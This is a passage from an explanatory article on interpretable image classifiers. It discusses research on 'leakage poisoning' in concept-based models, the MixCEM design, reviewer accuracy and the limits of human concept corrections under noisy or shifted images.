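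Designers often handle missing concepts by adding a side channel, which passes other information from the image to the head. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) kept only 22 of CUB's 112 concepts. A plain bottleneck then identified 56.5 percent of the birds, while a concept embedding model, which lets extra information through, identified 74.4 percent.

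They mainly asked what happens to corrections when the images change. They compared seven existing concept-based designs with a new one, MixCEM, on four image collections: CUB, animals (AwA2, with 85 concepts), celebrity faces (CelebA, with six) and small everyday photographs (CIFAR-10, with 143). For CUB and AwA2, they also made versions that lacked most of the concepts. In the main test, they added noise by setting as many as 10 percent of the values in each image to the minimum or maximum. They then used the data set's labels to correct randomly chosen groups of related concepts, such as all the wing colors.

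These are the results for three of the designs on CUB. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images first and noisy images second.

| Share of concept groups corrected | Plain bottleneck | Post-hoc model | Post-hoc model with a side channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0%, 14.4% | 69.0%, 3.8% | 71.8%, 4.3% |
| 20% | 80.4%, 38.3% | 77.0%, 15.5% | 76.3%, 9.8% |
| 80% | 97.3%, 96.6% | 84.8%, 74.5% | 86.3%, 40.6% |
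| All | 98.0%, 98.0% | 83.5%, 83.8% | 88.1%, 50.3% |

The side channel makes the post-hoc model slightly more accurate on clean images, but with every concept corrected it costs more than 33 points on noisy ones. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. The head computes

label scores = W × concept scores + contribution of the side channel + b

and a correction changes only the first term. Suppose the corrected concepts put the right species ahead by 2 points. On clean photographs the side channel shifts this lead by at most 1 point in either direction. If noise makes it shift the lead by −3, the wrong species wins by 1 point, and the reviewer has nothing left to correct.

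Concept embedding models have the same weakness in a less visible form. They compute two lists of numbers for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". A correction selects the right list, but the model computes both from the noisy image.

The plain bottleneck was bound to recover fully once someone had supplied all 112 concepts, because the image then no longer affects the label and accuracy has to be the same for clean and noisy images. In practice, a reviewer would correct only a few concepts, and with a fifth of the groups corrected, the plain model still misclassified most of the noisy bird images.

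The experiment also assumes that the reviewer never makes mistakes and describes the species rather than the bird in the picture, as CUB's usual labels do. For CIFAR-10, the "right" values come from CLIP rather than people. An image counted as having a concept if CLIP scored it above the median for that concept.

### A minimum standard for corrections

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a condition they call bounded intervenability. Whatever has happened to the image, it requires that

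accuracy after someone supplies some true concept values ≥ accuracy of the best possible guess from those values alone

Suppose the concept values a reviewer supplies leave four equally common species, so that the best guess is right 25 percent of the time. If the model is right only 10 percent of the time, the reviewer would do better to ignore it and pick one of the four. All of CUB's concepts together practically determine the species, so when the reviewer supplies them all, the minimum accuracy the model should reach is close to 100 percent. The post-hoc model with a side channel reaches only half of that.

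To estimate the minimum, they trained one network to predict labels while hiding each concept value with 25 percent probability. With 112 concepts, the training almost never included cases with most values missing. The network's predictions from a few concepts are therefore probably worse than the best possible ones, which makes the condition easier to pass when a reviewer has made only a few corrections.

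MixCEM tries to keep the benefit of a side channel while meeting this condition. For each concept, it learns one fixed list of numbers for "present" and one for "absent", which are the same for every image. It then adjusts both lists using the image:

list = fixed list + (1 − H) × adjustment from the image

H is the entropy of the concept's estimated probability. It is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when the probability is 0.5. The model keeps about 92 percent of the adjustment at a probability of 0.99, 53 percent at 0.9, and none at 0.5. The head receives a mixture of the two lists, weighted by the probability, and correcting the concept replaces this mixture with one of the lists. During training, an extra penalty makes the fixed lists useful on their own, and the model randomly drops some adjustments so that the head learns to work without them.

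On the nine-concept version of AwA2, correcting all nine concepts raised MixCEM's accuracy from 89 to 98 percent on clean images and from 17 to 84 percent on noisy ones. The post-hoc model without a side channel reached 74 percent on both. On these noisy images, MixCEM was up to 48 percentage points more accurate than the concept embedding model. It also did better after corrections when the images were blurred, shrunken or rotated, and when photographed house numbers replaced handwritten digits. Its accuracy generally stayed near or above the estimated minimum, except on CIFAR-10 and for part of the range on CelebA.

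MixCEM's drawbacks are moderate. On clean images without corrections, it was at most about 2 points less accurate than the best concept-based model. On CUB, a pass through the training data took 50 seconds, compared with 30 for the concept embedding model, and each prediction took about 4 percent longer. MixCEM also doesn't always recover fully, as the gap between 98 and 84 percent shows. If an image is too noisy for a reviewer to judge a concept, the reviewer can't correct it, and some of the harmful information may still get through.

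A more basic limit is that the adjustment shrinks only when the model becomes uncertain. Noise made the model uncertain in these experiments, but a failure of invariance doesn't necessarily do so. If a new camera raises a concept's estimated probability from 0.5 to 0.9 in every image, MixCEM lets more of the adjustment through, even though the images are now less like the training data.

On a smaller version of the CUB task, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues removed the training penalty for wrong concept scores. Corrections still greatly improved MixCEM's labels, because the head had learned how to use true values. A test in which people correct concepts therefore evaluates the head and provides little evidence about whether the original scores measured the concepts.

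### One wrong score or a wrong score for everyone

When the model reports large bone spurs and the X-ray shows small ones, a reviewer can't tell from that case whether the error is an isolated mistake or a failure of invariance. Correcting the score fixes the error for that patient either way. But if the second hospital's machine raises every score by one grade, the next patient's score will be wrong in the same way. If a radiologist corrects the scores for 50 of 1,000 X-rays, the other 950 stay unchanged. The lasting fix is to recalibrate or retrain the detector for that machine.

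A log of corrections can help distinguish isolated errors from systematic ones. If the errors are isolated, reviewers should raise scores about as often as they lower them. If 18 of 20 corrections at one hospital lower the score, chance is an unlikely explanation, since 20 flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly only about once in 2,500 tries. But if radiologists only review patients with high scores, most corrections will be downward even for a sound detector. It is safer to review a random sample from each hospital and compare the average corrections.

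Recalibrating the detector is not enough if the rule that links concepts to labels no longer holds in the new group. Suppose a blue jay has a yellow crown, and a reviewer correctly marks that concept as present. If the head that predicts labels from concepts was trained on ordinary birds, it will lower the score for blue jay, so the correction can push the label away from the true species.

Dropping a concept whose detector is unreliable can make a person's corrections less useful, because a reviewer helps most with concepts that the detector gets wrong but a person can see. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this with "has knees", which their detectors could only guess at because the pictures were too small. Setting its weight in the head to zero made the model more accurate before corrections, but correcting all the concepts then gained only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 points when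 the head still used knees.

### How good the reviewer has to be

The results so far assume that every correction is right. Skirzyński and colleagues also simulated an expert who judges each concept correctly 80 percent of the time. For the model with the true rule's concepts, accuracy rose from 84.5 to 88.6 percent when the expert answered at most one question per robot, but only to 86.0 percent when the expert answered all of them. Additional answers do harm when the detector is more accurate than the reviewer. For example, if a detector judges 95 percent of crowns correctly and a reviewer only 80 percent, overriding every score makes the scores less accurate.

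A language model that also judged about 80 percent of the concepts correctly helped much less than the simulated expert. Averaged over the two models with reliable concept labels, the language model recovered 11 percent of the gain from perfect corrections, compared with 42 percent for the expert. Its mistakes were concentrated on knees, where the detector also failed. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the two reviewers' answers about knees, the gains largely swapped too. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to choosing a reviewer, because images that are hard for the detector may also be hard for the person or program checking them.

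Their second benchmark measures how much work corrections save. A model checks computer-generated images of Sudoku boards, using one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks. A board is valid only if all 27 are correct. The model decides the boards on which its confidence is high, with a target of 99 percent accuracy on these, and passes the rest to a person.

At high resolution, the plain bottleneck decided 79.8 percent of the boards without help, compared with 2.6 percent for an ordinary network. When a person could check up to three concepts on each remaining board, the bottleneck decided 84.0 percent, and with no limit on checks it decided 88.5 percent. Because checking is also work, the share of concepts a person had to check is subtracted from these figures. That leaves 81.9 percent of the work saved with up to three checks and 74.5 percent with no limit, although for this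 model the differences are within the margin of error.

In three of the four concept-based designs, 38 to 49 percent of the boards on which the model had abstained remained undecided even after a person had verified all 27 concepts. By then the person knows whether the board is valid, but the head's prediction is still uncertain for boards with only a few violations.

Small detector errors also add up. At low resolution, the average accuracy of the 27 detectors fell from 97.5 to 92.3 percent, and the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from 25 to 59 percent. The plain bottleneck could decide only 58.8 percent of the low-resolution boards before any checks.

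Correcting concepts also requires choosing which ones to check. In the robot experiments, a program used the model's own scores to calculate how likely a correction was to change the label, and requested one only if the chance exceeded 20 percent. This saves time but misses confident mistakes. Suppose the model gives a yellow crown a probability of 0.99, and the label would change only if the crown weren't yellow. The program calculates a 1 percent chance that a correction would change the label, so it doesn't request one, even if the crown isn't yellow. A new camera that raises every score can produce many such mistakes, and also checking a few randomly chosen concepts would help to find them.

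Neither Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues nor Skirzyński and colleagues tested real reviewers. People can judge visible concepts well when asked directly, as Bader and colleagues' volunteers did with the swapped birds. But a reviewer usually sees the model's score first and may accept "yellow crown: 0.99" without looking closely. Researchers could measure the score's influence by showing one group a picture with a confidently wrong score and another group the picture alone, then comparing how often each group describes the crown correctly.
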